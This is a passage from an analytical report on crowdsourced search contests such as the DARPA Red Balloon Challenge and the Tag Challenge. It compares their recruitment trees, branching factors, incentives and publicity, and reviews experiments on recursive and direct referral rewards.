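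None of these sources explains the differences. Timing may account for some of them, because people were still signing up on Saturday, so later counts would be higher. It can't account for all of them, since DARPA gave 5,400 for the same 36 hours. Perhaps some early totals included duplicate or incomplete sign-ups that the researchers later removed. The figure of 4,400 is the safest to use because it comes from the team's own analysis of its records. The similar figure of 4,367 is a separate count of individuals who registered with DARPA for the whole contest.

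DARPA's total of 350,000 contest participants includes people who only knew about the hunt. Groundspeak's membership alone could account for a large part of it, and someone who followed two teams might be counted twice. The MIT sign-ups equal little more than 1% of the total.

### The shape of the recruitment trees

Pickard and colleagues found 845 recruitment trees in the MIT data, each starting with someone who joined without a recruiter. The average tree had about five people, but the largest had 602, about one in seven of all recruits. The deepest tree had 14 levels.

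*The limits of social mobilization* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013) reports that 611 people signed up directly and recruited nobody. If the 845 chains include all of them, only 234 chains had more than one member, and those had about 16 members on average.

Excluding lone sign-ups, 56% of participants recruited no one (the attrition rate), and the average participant recruited 0.93 people (the branching factor). The 44% who did recruit brought in about two people each on average, though a few brought in many more. Including lone sign-ups lowers the branching factor to 0.80.

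Recruits also tended to live farther from their recruiters than friends usually do, judging by a model of friendships on the blogging site LiveJournal. Pickard and colleagues suggest that people made a special effort to recruit distant friends because a wider spread of recruits improved their chances of a reward. Public posts could also explain the pattern, since they reach distant acquaintances as easily as near ones.

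### Why the average is always below one

Once the branching factor exceeds one, each round of recruits is larger than the one before, and the crowd can grow explosively. Pickard and colleagues observed that MIT's branching factor was close to one, and said that recruitment ended because the task was complete. An average close to one doesn't by itself show that the crowd was about to grow explosively when the last balloon was found.

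In any finished set of trees, everyone has exactly one recruiter except the people who started the trees. The number of successful recruitments is therefore the number of people minus the number of trees. Dividing by the number of people gives the average per person:

1 − (trees / people)

For the MIT team, 1 − 845/4,400 is about 0.81, almost the same as the published 0.80. Using 5,400 people gives 0.84, which is another reason to prefer the lower count. Leaving out the 611 lone sign-ups gives 1 − 234/3,789, or about 0.94, compared with the published 0.93. The result is always below one and gets close to one whenever the trees are large, regardless of why they are large.

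If a celebrity recruits 999 people and none of them recruits anybody, the average number of recruits per person is 0.999, although growth has stopped. The average is also 0.999 if one person recruits two others, each of them recruits two more, and so on until the contest ends after nine rounds with 1,023 people. In that case, the number of new recruits was doubling every round.

Telling these cases apart requires comparing successive rounds, or looking only at people who had time to recruit. Rutherford and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, partly did this. They excluded the lone sign-ups and an unusually large first round, in which the MIT team itself recruited 164 people, and estimated a branching factor of 0.89. They described recruitment after that round as well below the tipping point, with many trees that steadily died out. The MIT crowd therefore seems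 unlikely to have been on the verge of explosive growth.

When the true branching factor *b* is below one, the final size of the crowd depends heavily on how many people start trees. Each starter leads to an average of 1/(1 − *b*) participants, including the starter, which is five people if *b* is 0.8 and about nine if it is 0.89. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020), in *Impossible by Conventional Means*, also stress the importance of the first generation of recruits when the factor is below one. Payments to recruiters can multiply the number of people who arrive through publicity or personal contacts, but someone still has to find those first few hundred people.

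### Comparison with a newsletter

Pickard and colleagues assessed their recruitment by comparing it with an e-mail marketing campaign in which a company encouraged readers of its online newsletter, in 11 European markets, to recommend it to friends. Iribarren and Moro had tracked the campaign in *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks* (2007). According to their later paper, *Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (2011), senders could win a laptop in a lottery if the friend clicked on the link, the friend would win one too, and nobody had to subscribe to enter.

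Only 8.79% of people who received a recommendation sent any themselves. Those who did wrote to 2.96 people on average. Multiplying the two gives a branching factor of 0.26.

| | MIT team | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | About 4,400 who signed up | 31,183 who sent or received a recommendation |
| Trees | 845 | 7,188 |
| Largest tree | 602 people | 146 people |
| Published branching factor | 0.80, or 0.93 without lone sign-ups | 0.26 |
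| Published attrition rate | 56% | 91% |
| 1 − (trees / people) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Duration | Three days | Three months |

The two studies measured attrition and branching differently, so the MIT team's far better figures are not directly comparable with Iribarren and Moro's. Iribarren and Moro counted everyone who received an e-mail, including people who ignored it, whereas the MIT researchers counted only people who were already interested enough to sign up. The 0.26 figure is the number of further people the average recipient e-mailed, although Pickard and colleagues described it as the number of people each spreader got to sign up.

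A comparable attrition rate for the MIT team would have to include everyone who saw an invitation and did nothing, and nobody knows how many people that was. Rutherford and colleagues put the number of visitors to the team's website at 100,000. About 1,700 people recruited somebody, which is 1.7% of those visitors and well below the newsletter's 8.79%. This comparison isn't fair either, because many visitors probably came from news stories rather than a friend's message, but it shows how much the result depends on whom the researchers count.

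The branching factors also aren't directly comparable, because the newsletter's 0.26 excludes the people who started trees, while MIT's averages include them. Applying the tree formula to both gives nearly equal figures, 0.77 for the newsletter and 0.81 for MIT. But every newsletter tree had at least two people, so the fairest comparison is between 0.77 and MIT's 0.94, which excludes lone sign-ups. The MIT chains probably did spread better, as their larger trees also suggest, but the advantage was smaller than comparing 0.93 with 0.26 implies.

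MIT's recruitment was clearly faster than the newsletter campaign's. Newsletter recipients who forwarded the message took 1.5 days on average, and one took 69 days. The curve that Pickard and colleagues fitted to the MIT data implies an average of about nine hours between a recruiter's sign-up and the recruit's. MIT sign-ups came in two daytime bursts, on Friday and Saturday, whereas activity in the newsletter campaign declined steadily. The contest's deadline accounts for part of the difference, since nobody could join the MIT team two months late. But a deadline also gives people a reason to act immediately. The balloons would be gone by evening, and the newsletter campaign had nothing as urgent.

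Even a perfect comparison of the numbers wouldn't isolate the effect of the recursive incentive, because one group was recommending a company newsletter for a chance to win a laptop, while the other was inviting friends to join a nationwide search for balloons.

### Incentive, publicity or fun

In the 2011 *Science* version of their paper, Pickard and colleagues argued that the incentive played the dominant role in the public response on Twitter. They collected about 100 million tweets, an estimated 20% to 30% of all public tweets from the month around the contest, and counted those that mentioned any of five leading teams.

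GTRI drew few tweets, which Pickard and colleagues took as a sign that altruism alone can't gather a large crowd. Hotz and the geocachers each produced a burst of tweets that soon faded. Tweets about the MIT team continued until the end of the hunt and reached a level similar to Hotz's, although the team had started without a following. When news organizations reported MIT's victory, tweets about the team fell. Pickard and colleagues concluded that the incentive, rather than MIT's name or media coverage, drove the response.

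The fall in tweets is weak evidence for this. Once the hunt was over, nobody had a reason to share a recruiting link, so the number would have dropped whatever caused the earlier interest. The steady response is also less impressive than it sounds, because MIT had to sustain it for only two days, during the week the contest got the most coverage. GTRI had begun recruiting when few people had heard of the balloons. Pickard and colleagues acknowledged that comparisons with other teams were limited because the contest wasn't designed as an experiment.

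Still, Briscoe of GTRI, a rival team, told MIT News in *Searching for balloons in a social network* that the payments did seem to have given people more motivation to form a network.

DARPA reached a different conclusion after 53 interviews with competitors. It found "little clear decisive advantage" in the strategy or execution of MIT and GTRI over the other teams, but thought the two had received far more media exposure. CNN Headline News featured the MIT team on the day of the hunt, which helped make it one of the teams people preferred to report balloons to. DARPA also thought the recursive scheme spread partly because the contest was like a game and taking part required little.

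DARPA had good evidence that publicity mattered to the contest as a whole. Traffic to its website jumped after the *New York Times* story, and more visitors came from news sites such as the *Times* than from Facebook, and more from Facebook than from Google. The evidence on individual teams is weaker, because the ten military officers who rated each team's strategy and coverage did so after the interviews, when they already knew who had won. National coverage also didn't help the Harvard team, while DeciNena found seven balloons without any.

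Rutherford and colleagues later reported that the MIT team learned of five of the ten balloons from people outside any recruitment tree. Those people may well have wanted the $2,000 finder's reward, and some may have heard about the team from a friend whose link they didn't use. But no recruiter could earn anything from their reports, so the recursive part of the incentive had a traceable role in finding at most five balloons.

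Publicity and incentives may also have worked together. News coverage could bring people to the website, where the payments gave them a reason to invite others. If so, the crowd can't be divided into a share produced by each. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, which members of the MIT team wrote with competitors and DARPA staff, is more cautious than the *Science* paper. It calls the causes of the difference between MIT and GTRI "difficult to determine" and cites the unpredictable spread of messages on social media.

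Although this was a single uncontrolled contest, it shows that thousands of strangers can sign up within two days with no guarantee of payment. It also refutes some claims about what a team needs. Personal payment wasn't essential, since GTRI found nine balloons without paying anyone, and neither was long preparation, since Hotz found eight without it. Harvard's failure shows that publicity isn't enough.

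It is harder to tell how much each advantage contributed to MIT's success, because the team had the payments, a famous name, television coverage and good timing all at once. The Red Balloon Race team is the closest comparison because it had the name and referral payments without the same coverage. It apparently found two fewer balloons, but luck or trading could explain the gap as easily as television coverage. To measure the effect of the payments, an organizer would have to offer them to some people at random and make a different offer to the rest.

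### What each recruit cost

Peter Lee, one of DARPA's organizers, said the MIT team got huge participation from "shockingly little money", according to Discover. The $40,000 prize comes to between $7 and $9 per recruit, depending on which count of recruits is right.

The recruits received less than that. Under the team's rule, $2,000 of the $4,000 for a balloon went to charity if the finder had no recruiter. With five such balloons, finders and recruiters received at most $30,000, and the rule implies they received at least $25,000. That is about $6 or $7 per sign-up, and no more than $150 for each of the 200 or more reported sightings.

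These averages are low because the team paid only for success. Nearly everyone who joined received nothing, and nobody would have received anything if another team had won. DARPA supplied the prize, so the MIT researchers risked their time but not their own money. One of them, Wei Pan, told Scientific American that they had wanted to see what they could do "with minimal cost to us".

The figure also leaves out the publicity, which DARPA and the news media provided free. A coordinator with a task nobody had heard of would have to pay to reach the first recruits. Suppose advertising costs $50 per signup. With a branching factor of 0.8, each of these recruits leads to four more on average, so the advertising cost per participant falls to $10, before any rewards. If the task is dull or worrying and the branching factor drops to 0.3, the cost is $35.

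## Later search contests and whether the result was repeated

MIT's win might have been luck, and DARPA ended its 2010 report by proposing further experiments. The most relevant to a remote coordinator was a balloon hunt in a foreign country, with team leaders required to stay outside that country. It would have tested how outsiders recruit and shown how observers inside the country organized themselves and dealt with the foreigners. DARPA also suggested asking teams to get a message to a particular person at an unknown location and bring back a reply.

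DARPA held another public hunt in 2012, with targets in American cities. The Tag Challenge, which the US State Department funded that spring, was the closest thing to a test abroad.

### The Tag Challenge

On 31 March 2012, five volunteers played jewel thieves in Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington. At 8 a.m. local time, the organizers published a mug shot and a short back story for each city's "suspect". Each suspect wore a T-shirt with the contest logo and a code, and spent 12 hours following an itinerary that resembled a normal day. The New York suspect started at Columbia University, had breakfast at a nearby café, took the subway to the World Trade Center site and went shopping. The first team to photograph all five suspects with their codes legible would win $5,000.

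People are harder to find than balloons because they look like everyone else from a distance and they move, so someone who isn't on a street at noon may be there at one o'clock.

The winning team, CrowdScanner, found three of the five suspects. Its members worked in the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Australia and California, and included Manuel Cebrian from the MIT balloon team. None of them was in a target city. Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues describe the team's incentives in *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization*. If the team won, anyone who photographed a suspect would get $500, and the person who had recruited the photographer would get $100. Recruiters would also get $1 for each of the first 2,000 people signed up. The rewards for five suspects and 2,000 recruits would total $5,000.

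The reward scheme in the Tag Challenge was simpler than the balloon scheme and not really recursive, because the reward for a find went no further than the finder's own recruiter. The contest therefore tested whether a remote team could repeat the result, but not whether the halving rule works.

In an interview for Popular Science's *How To Track Down International Jewel Thieves Via Facebook*, Cebrian explained how each photograph arrived. The team had given up on Bratislava when a computer scientist at a university there sent in a photograph, about three hours after the mug shot appeared. He had read about the team on Slashdot, a technology news site. A Harvard graduate student who had heard of the team through a mailing list found the New York suspect in Grand Central Station at about 1 p.m. The Washington suspect's back story described her as a coffee addict. David Alan Grier, the president-elect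 of the IEEE Computer Society, checked a couple of coffee shops on his way home from work and found her in a Starbucks at 7:20 p.m., 40 minutes before the deadline. Route Fifty (2012) reported that finding the suspects took about seven hours each in Bratislava and New York, and 11 in Washington.

CrowdScanner's crowd was much smaller than the one MIT had assembled. Rahwan told Route Fifty that "thousands" were aware of the contest and ready to report a sighting. But Rahwan and colleagues later counted only about 500 visits to the team's website during the contest and the 24 hours before it. Fewer than 50 people had "liked" the team's Facebook page, and just over 300 had seen it before the contest. The team received one genuine submission from each of the three cities. Three people did everything the prize required, and two of them were already interested in crowdsourcing.

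Rahwan and colleagues concluded that social networks had played no explicit role in the victory. Most visitors to the site came from a Slashdot post and comments the team had left in forums. Cebrian guessed early on that news sites had been 100 to 1,000 times as effective as individuals.

No rival team found more than one suspect, even though one offered almost the same rewards as CrowdScanner. That team, Tag Team, offered $400 to a finder and $100 to the finder's recruiter, and promised the other $500 per suspect to charity. TeamRave offered finders the full $1,000 and recruiters nothing. Tag Team's Twitter following had jumped from 37 to more than 12,000 overnight, apparently because it had bought fake followers, but few people joined afterwards. Rahwan and colleagues attributed their own success to credibility. Someone with a photograph had to have heard of the team, believe it would pay,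 and expect it to win. Having one of the balloon hunt's winners on the team presumably helped with all three.

The Bratislava search came closer than any other in these contests to the experiment DARPA had proposed. A team with no one in Slovakia found a man there from a photograph within hours. But the team found him through someone who read an English-language technology site and shared the organizers' interest in the subject. Reaching that person is much easier than recruiting among Slovaks in general. Being close to a target also didn't guarantee finding it. Some team members were in Southampton, an hour from London, but no team found the London suspect. No team found the Stockholm suspect either.

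Rahwan and colleagues wrote that their work showed "we can find any person (who isn't particularly hiding) in less than 12 hours." Finding three people out of five doesn't support that claim, since the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95% if the cities are treated as independent trials. Cebrian was more careful in the interview, saying he couldn't yet tell whether the team had been lucky to find three or had missed the other two "by one hour, or by one recruit".

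### Whether people aimed their messages

Participants in the balloon hunt did not know where the balloons were, so the best they could do was tell everybody. Tag Challenge participants knew the five cities in advance and could pass the message to a friend in London, or to someone likely to know people in Bratislava. *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013) examined whether people in a hurry choose recipients this way or broadcast the message. The researchers included members of the winning team and organizers of the contest.

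The researchers studied tweets about the contest, excluding those sent by the teams. In the last six days before the contest, the share of tweets that named a particular user, who would then receive an alert, rose to about 70%. The share of named users who were within 25 kilometers of the center of a target city also rose, to about 65%. Over the last 50 days, visits to the contest's website came from places closer and closer to the five cities.

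About 46% of tweets (70% × 65%) were therefore directed at someone in a target city. Some of these would have gone there anyway, because London and New York attract much of the world's communication. To estimate that share, Rutherford and colleagues simulated a message moving at random among 280 large metropolitan areas. They assumed that people in two cities communicate more if there are more flights between them, and that some messages stay in the same city. The simulated message spent only 5% of its time in the five target cities.

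Rutherford and colleagues then added deliberate targeting to the simulation. At each step, with probability *g*, the message moved to the connected city nearest a target, regardless of how many flights there were. The simulation came close to the observed 46% when *g* was about 30%. The estimate that roughly one message in three was targeted comes from this fit, not from a count of messages. They consider it a lower bound because the model assumes people can use any connection to a target city, however weak.

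The estimate is based on little data. Rutherford and colleagues had 1,263 relevant tweets from eight weeks, about 22 a day, and 1,000 visitors to the website. The evidence for a rise in directed tweets comes from about a week of daily figures. They were confident that this sample represented the much larger number of private messages, but had no private messages to check it against.

It is also unclear how many of the directed tweets were attempts to recruit, because people also name other users when they reply to them or credit them for a link. Local interest could explain much of the convergence too. A hunt in London is more exciting to Londoners, who would visit the website and tell other Londoners about it even if nobody abroad had sent the message their way. The simulation accounts for ordinary conversation within a city, but not for a subject that interests people in five particular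 cities more than people elsewhere.

The contest also gives no evidence that targeting messages helped find anybody. Cebrian said the three finders learned of the team from a news site and from mailing lists, and he didn't mention a directed tweet in any of these cases. People probably did aim some of their messages, as they had in the small-world experiments.

Rutherford and colleagues called their result "12 hours of separation", but that figure includes only the search itself. The organizers had announced the contest two months earlier, and tweets and website visits tended to rise when the press covered it.

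### The Langley Castle knights

Nine months before the Tag Challenge, a hotel in the north of England ran a contest that copied MIT's scheme much more closely. Alstott, Madnick and Velu (2014) analyzed it in *Homophily and the Speed of Social Mobilization*. On 2 and 3 July 2011, participants searched for five knights in British parks. Three were people in armor. The other two existed only in Google Maps and Google Earth, so that people abroad could look for them, and over 30% of participants were from outside the United Kingdom. Each knight's shield had a code that the finder had to report.

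The first person to report a knight won £1,000, the finder's recruiter won £500, that person's recruiter won £250, and so on up the chain. The founders of the three largest teams also won £1,000, £500 and £250, and any team that found more than one knight won a £250 bonus. The hotel paid these rewards itself, so finders, unlike the MIT recruits, didn't have to worry about whether their team would win.

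Together, the teams had found all five knights by the end of the second day, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Find the Knights This Weekend*. The hotel announced each find on its website, so no team had to find all five, and nobody wasted time on a knight that someone else had already reported.

Registration had opened on 1 June, and 1,089 people signed up. They formed 148 teams, but in 97 of those the founder recruited nobody. The other 51 teams averaged 19 members. Altogether, 152 people recruited the 941 who joined through someone else.

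Alstott and colleagues found that team sizes followed much the same pattern as in the balloon hunt, with many tiny teams and a few large ones. Excluding people who joined alone and recruited nobody, Langley participants recruited an average of 0.95 others each, against 0.94 for MIT by the same calculation. But Langley depended much more on a small number of energetic recruiters. About 85% of its participants in this group recruited nobody, compared with 56% at MIT, and those who did recruit brought in about six people each instead of two.

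The biggest difference was in recruitment speed. On average, recruits registered 6.7 days after their recruiters, and the longest gap was 26.6 days. The MIT team's average was about nine hours, roughly one-eighteenth as long.

### Which ties worked fastest

Alstott and colleagues also looked at which recruits signed up soonest after their recruiters. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a trait changes the chance that someone who hasn't yet joined will do so on a given day. They accounted for the date, the size of each person's following and the length of the chain.

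Recruits joined fastest when they lived in the same city as their recruiter, and slowest when they lived in another country. They also joined faster if they and their recruiter had first heard of the contest through the same kind of source. People who had heard directly from the hotel were quickest, followed by those who had heard from family and then from friends, while those who had heard through their own organization or the media were slowest.

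Having a recruiter of the same sex or age group made no clear difference to speed, although women recruited other women faster than men recruited other men. The age results are harder to interpret. Older recruits were slower overall, but among recruits whose recruiter was in their own age group, older ones were faster. The fastest combination was a young recruiter and an older recruit.

These differences are among people who eventually joined. Alstott and colleagues couldn't observe anyone who ignored an invitation, so the types of ties that recruited people quickly may not have recruited them often. Participants could also skip the questions about themselves, and the researchers knew both ages for only about half of the 941 pairs. Alstott and colleagues disclosed that Madnick is a part-owner of the hotel, which collected the data, though it is hard to see how he would gain from these findings.

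Recruits joined fastest when they lived in the same city as their recruiter, but in a search contest these recruits add the least new ground. MIT's recruits, by contrast, tended to live unusually far from their recruiters. Fast local recruiting would be useful for a task in one place, such as getting 50 people to the same square.

### Why the balloon hunt was faster

The deadline is probably the main reason for the difference in speed. MIT's recruits had about two days to join, while Langley's had about a month. In each contest, the average gap between a recruiter joining and their recruit joining was about a fifth of the time available. Two contests are too few to establish a rule, and part of the difference was unavoidable, because nobody can take a week to join a contest that lasts two days. But Langley's recruits also joined faster as the contest approached, which fits the idea that they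 put off joining as long as they could.

If so, a coordinator can speed up recruitment by setting a short deadline, but loses everyone who would have joined later. The MIT team could do without those people because so many others were paying attention to the balloons that week.

Publicity explains the size of the crowds better than it explains the delay between a recruiter joining and their recruit joining. Langley Castle advertised through its website, newsletters, e-mail lists, Facebook pages and press releases, and attracted about a quarter as many people in a month as MIT did in two days. National newspapers and broadcasters had covered the balloon hunt. But people who heard about the Langley contest through the media were among the slowest to join, so more coverage might have brought in more recruits without making them join sooner.

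The difference in rewards probably doesn't explain why people joined the MIT team 18 times as fast. An MIT finder stood to win $2,000, against about $1,500 for a Langley finder, but the MIT reward was less certain because it was payable only if the team won. The event itself may have mattered more. A Pentagon agency's nationwide race is more exciting than a hotel's anniversary promotion, and the effect of that excitement can't be separated from the effect of the deadline.

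### A hunt without publicity

DARPA's 2012 contest, the CLIQR Quest ("Cash for Locating and Identifying Quick Response Codes"), tested the effect of publicity more directly by withholding it. The prize was again $40,000, and there were only seven targets. At 11 a.m. on 23 February, posters with the DARPA logo and a QR code appeared in American cities. Only then did DARPA announce the contest, on Twitter, and it left participants to spread the word.

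DARPA's deputy director, Kaigham Gabriel, said the agency wanted "zero excitation through public Agency announcements" (Gianchandani, *The DARPA Challenge That Didn't Go Viral*, 2012). Jay Schnitzer, who headed the office in charge, said the surprise start was meant to resemble a humanitarian crisis, in which people have to organize without warning (Nextgov, *Cash left on the table in DARPA contest*, 2012).

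The best entrant found three codes in the first 18 hours. The contest stayed open for another two weeks, but no entrant found more than three. DARPA paid the winner a share of the prize proportional to the three codes found.

Between them, however, the entrants had found all seven codes, so any team that had gathered everyone's reports would have won the full $40,000. No team was well enough known for everyone who noticed a poster to report to it, and the teams evidently didn't trade enough to make up for that. Publicity tells people that there is something to look for and helps them settle on the same team to tell. The lack of it here seems to have kept people from settling on one team rather than from noticing the posters.

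This contest isn't directly comparable to the balloon hunt, because a poster is much easier to miss than an eight-foot balloon, finders had to scan the code with a smartphone, and a second contest was less of a novelty. Still, the same agency offered the same prize for fewer targets and allowed 15 days, and the best team found less than half of the targets. For a coordinator whose task nobody has heard of, this contest is a more realistic precedent than the balloon hunt.

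### Slower searches

The balloon hunt inspired the MyHeartMap Challenge, which the University of Pennsylvania ran in Philadelphia in early 2012. Participants photographed and reported defibrillators, the devices that restart a heart, so that the university could map them. The person or team that reported the most would win $10,000, provided that participants reported at least 750 in total or one team reported 500. The organizers also offered $50 for each of a set of devices they had picked in advance.

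About 300 teams and individuals reported more than 1,500 defibrillators, or about five each, in eight weeks, two more than the organizers had planned. The contest easily passed its own threshold, but nobody knew how many defibrillators Philadelphia had, so the share that participants found can't be calculated. The task also depended less on recruiting than a balloon hunt does, because one person can find more defibrillators by searching more buildings, while finding a balloon in a distant state requires reaching someone near it.

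On 15 August 2009, a few months before the balloon hunt, the writer Evan Ratliff set out to disappear within the United States for 30 days. *Wired* magazine offered $5,000 to anyone who found him, and Ratliff would get $3,000 if he lasted the month. Hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, joined the hunt, according to *'Missing' Wired Magazine Writer Tracked Down* (Heussner, 2009). They caught him in New Orleans after 25 days (MPR News, *Hiding your online tracks*, 2010).

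The group that caught Ratliff formed quickly and without pay. Jeff Reifman, a former Microsoft manager in Seattle, read about the hunt on 24 August and three days later launched a Facebook application where people could discuss it, according to Knight Foundation's *How he got found*. The search ended twelve days later. Hunters had traced Ratliff's internet address and noticed that a Twitter account he ran under another name was following a New Orleans pizzeria that served the gluten-free food he needed. One of them told the owner about the hunt, and the owner asked his staff to watch for Ratliff. The owner collected the $5,000, according to VICE.

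Under MIT's rule, whoever had brought in the pizzeria owner would have earned half as much as he did. Nobody had promised such a payment here, and people helped anyway, which suggests that a good puzzle can partly replace a referral payment. The searchers also had more information than a real fugitive would have left them. *Wired* posted clues throughout, as CBS News' *Found* reported. In the final week, it also gave Ratliff extra challenges and published them in code for the searchers to solve, as Thompson (2009) described in *Wired Tests Writer With a Series of Bold Challenges*.

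### How the successes distort the record

| Contest | Prize | Lead time | Recruits | Time taken | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Evan Ratliff, 2009 | $5,000 | None | Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of searchers | 25 days | 1 of 1 |
| Balloon hunt, MIT team, 2009 | $40,000 | 37 days | About 4,400 | 8 hours 52 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| Langley Castle, all teams, 2011 | About $16,500 | One month | 1,089 | Within two days | 5 of 5 |
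| MyHeartMap, all entrants, 2012 | $10,000, plus $50 bonuses | Not known | About 300 teams and individuals | Eight weeks | More than 1,500 of an unknown total |
| CLIQR Quest, best entrant, 2012 | $40,000 | None | Not known | 18 hours for three, then no more in two weeks | 3 of 7 |
| Tag Challenge, CrowdScanner, 2012 | $5,000 | Two months | Not known; about 500 website visits around the day | About 11 hours | 3 of 5 |

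The balloon hunt, the CLIQR Quest and the Tag Challenge are the most comparable of these, because each required one team to locate several targets spread over a large area. Only in the balloon hunt, by far the most famous of the three, did a team find every target. The best teams in the other two found a combined six of 12. Half is therefore a better guess than all for how many targets a well-run team would find, though someone who knows only about the balloon hunt would expect complete success.

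Even half is too high an estimate for a typical team, because it is based on the winners' results. Of the 50 to 100 serious teams in the balloon hunt, one found all ten balloons, and only 19 found more than five. An organizer who copies MIT's methods may do no better than the average team that offered money. Simulations of the hunt also suggest a substantial risk of failure.

Winners write most of the detailed accounts, which adds to the distortion. They have the data and a result that journal editors want to publish. The MIT team analyzed its own recruitment trees, and CrowdScanner analyzed its own publicity. Rutherford and colleagues noted that they had no access to other teams' data. A fair test of the payments would need the recruitment tree of a team that offered similar payments and failed, but nobody has published one.

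The two famous wins are also not independent. Cebrian was on both teams, and by 2012 CrowdScanner could introduce him to journalists as one of the people who had found the balloons. The second win might show that he had brought a method that works, or that a reputation makes it easier to attract the next crowd. The difference matters for newcomers, who could quickly copy the method but not the reputation.

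Despite this bias, the failures of the CLIQR Quest and of the search for the two suspects who got away are on record, because government agencies had paid for the contests and announced the results. It is probably harder to find a failed hunt run by a company or a club that attracted 30 people and ended without a winner. No one knows how many of those there were, so no one can calculate a true success rate. All six contests in the table also date from 2009 to 2012, when far fewer people carried smartphones. The same offers might spread faster today or get lost among many more messages.

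## Experiments and simulations of recruitment

The contests mixed rewards with publicity, reputation and fun, so researchers have tried to isolate the effect of rewards. Some have offered different rewards to similar groups of people and counted the recruits. Others have simulated the balloon hunt on a computer, where they can change one condition and rerun the search hundreds of times.

### A recursive prize for climate ideas

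Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, used recursive payments to look for people with good ideas. MIT's Climate CoLab, a website where anyone can propose ways to deal with climate change, typically gives one winner a grand prize of $10,000. From April 2014 the site also promised $1,000 to whoever referred the winner, with the amount halving at each step up the chain of referrals. People could pass on a personal link without joining the site.

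More than 36,000 people clicked on a link, but only about 1,000 of them created a link of their own to share, and 351 joined the site. Existing members or staff had directly recruited 309 of those who joined, and the other 42 came through other newcomers, so most of the successful chains were one step long.

The people who did join were unusually active:

| | Referred members | Other members |
|---|---|---|
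| Members | 351 | 78,039 |
| Wrote a proposal | 57 (16%) | 1,227 (1.6%) |
| Became finalists | 16 (4.6%) | 228 (0.3%) |
| Finalists as a share of those who wrote a proposal | 28% | 19% |

This doesn't show that recursive rewards work better than direct ones, because nobody received a direct offer. It doesn't even show that they work better than no reward, because the "other members" are everyone who had ever registered, for whatever reason, while the referred members had followed a link to a page about a $10,000 prize. An ordinary e-mail about the prize might have attracted people who were just as keen.

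The 42 indirect recruits are the best evidence on the recursive part of the offer, since a direct reward gives people no reason to recruit someone who will only pass the message on. Five of the indirect recruits wrote proposals, and three of those five became finalists. Of the 52 direct recruits who wrote proposals, 13 became finalists. The numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). One indirect recruit won the $10,000 in 2014, so the site had to pay the people in the chain that led to the winner.

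### Recursive and direct rewards side by side

Naroditskiy, Stein and colleagues (2014), in *Referral Incentives in Crowdfunding*, ran the comparison that the climate contest lacked. They built a website supporting a cancer charity, where each person who signed up added one point to a public total. The researchers would give the charity £500 when the total reached 1,000 points and another £500 at 10,000. After signing up, each person saw one of four offers, chosen at random, for inviting friends:

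| Extra points for each friend who signs up | People | Tried to share | Brought in at least one friend | Friends who signed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| 1 | 104 | 13% | 5% | 6 |
| 3 | 103 | 21% | 11% | 24 |
| 1, plus ½ for a friend's friend, ¼ for the next, and so on | 103 | 18% | 1% | 2 |

The recursive offer added rewards to the one-point offer but did no better. The offer of three points for direct referrals worked best on every measure, and it drew significantly more sign-ups than the recursive offer (*p* = 0.007).

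The recursive group's two sign-ups probably make the offer look worse than it was. Every visitor saw the same page regardless of who had sent them, so their failure to sign up is weak evidence about the offer. The recursive group's links brought 103 visits to the site, about as many as the one-point group's 98 and about half the three-point group's 218.

The experiment also couldn't test the main argument for recursive payments, which is that they keep a chain going. The website assigned every newcomer to an offer at random, so a person who joined through the recursive offer had only about a one in four chance of seeing it too. The results show only how the promise affected the first person's decision to share, not what happens when everyone in a chain has the same promise. And the rewards were points toward a target that was plainly out of reach, since the total had only just passed 2,000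 when the experiment ended.

Even so, the result is a reason not to copy the MIT rule by default. If most recruitment chains will end after one step, rewards for indirect recruits are worth very little to anyone, and a larger direct reward is easier to explain. Duhaime and colleagues also thought the unfamiliar rule was hard to communicate quickly.

### Paying for each friend

There is better evidence that paying for referrals works at all. Much of it comes from respondent-driven sampling, which health researchers use to reach people who are hard to find. They recruit a few participants, called seeds, and ask them to recruit people they know. In the online version, the seeds send links.

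Eddy, Sacks-Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Recruitment of Adolescents Aged 16-18 Years in a Web-Based Peer Network*, randomly assigned 463 young Australians to one of two payment schemes for a survey. In one group, the initial participants (seeds) and any friends they recruited each received a flat 5 Australian dollars (US$3.29). In the other, each member of a circle of friends received 5 dollars plus 5 for each friend who completed the survey, up to 30 dollars.

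Among the 319 seeds with complete data, those with the larger offer recruited an average of 0.25 friends each, compared with 0.06 for those with the flat payment. In the larger-offer group, 18.5% recruited at least one friend, compared with 5.6% in the flat group. More people in the flat group dropped out after learning what they would get, which could have biased the comparison. But counting all 463 seeds, and assuming that the dropouts recruited nobody, still gives shares of about 13% and 4%.

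Paying per friend therefore multiplied recruitment by about four, from a very low base. The seeds named 1,069 close friends, and 55 of them completed the survey, fewer than the 92 the researchers had expected. The published averages imply that each extra friend cost about 22 Australian dollars in additional payments, because the rewards also went to seeds and friends who would have taken part anyway.

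Recruiting the seeds and their friends was slow, taking about ten weeks over two years. Advertisements on Snapchat and TikTok produced no participants. Most seeds came from a panel of students who regularly answer surveys for small payments. Seeds from Instagram or Facebook were about twice as likely to bring in the friends they had named, although that estimate is imprecise.

The Australian friends couldn't recruit anyone in turn. Studies that let the chains continue also suggest that payment matters, though they didn't assign it at random. *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* describes an unpaid pilot among Belgian men who have sex with men, which began with 24 seeds and died out after three rounds, with 25 completed surveys. The main study, which offered gift cards worth €10 to €30, began with 38 seeds and died out after seven rounds, with 151 completed surveys. Its survey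 took ten minutes instead of 20, which may account for part of the improvement. *Implementation of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* reports that in a study of electronic cigarette users in Rio de Janeiro, no chains started until the researchers raised the payment.

These payments also attract the false-name attacks that the theory predicts. *Identifying the Most Effective Recruitment Strategy Using Financial Reimbursements*, the protocol for the Australian trial, cites an earlier study in which participants made up e-mail addresses to increase their referral counts.

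### Who should get the reward

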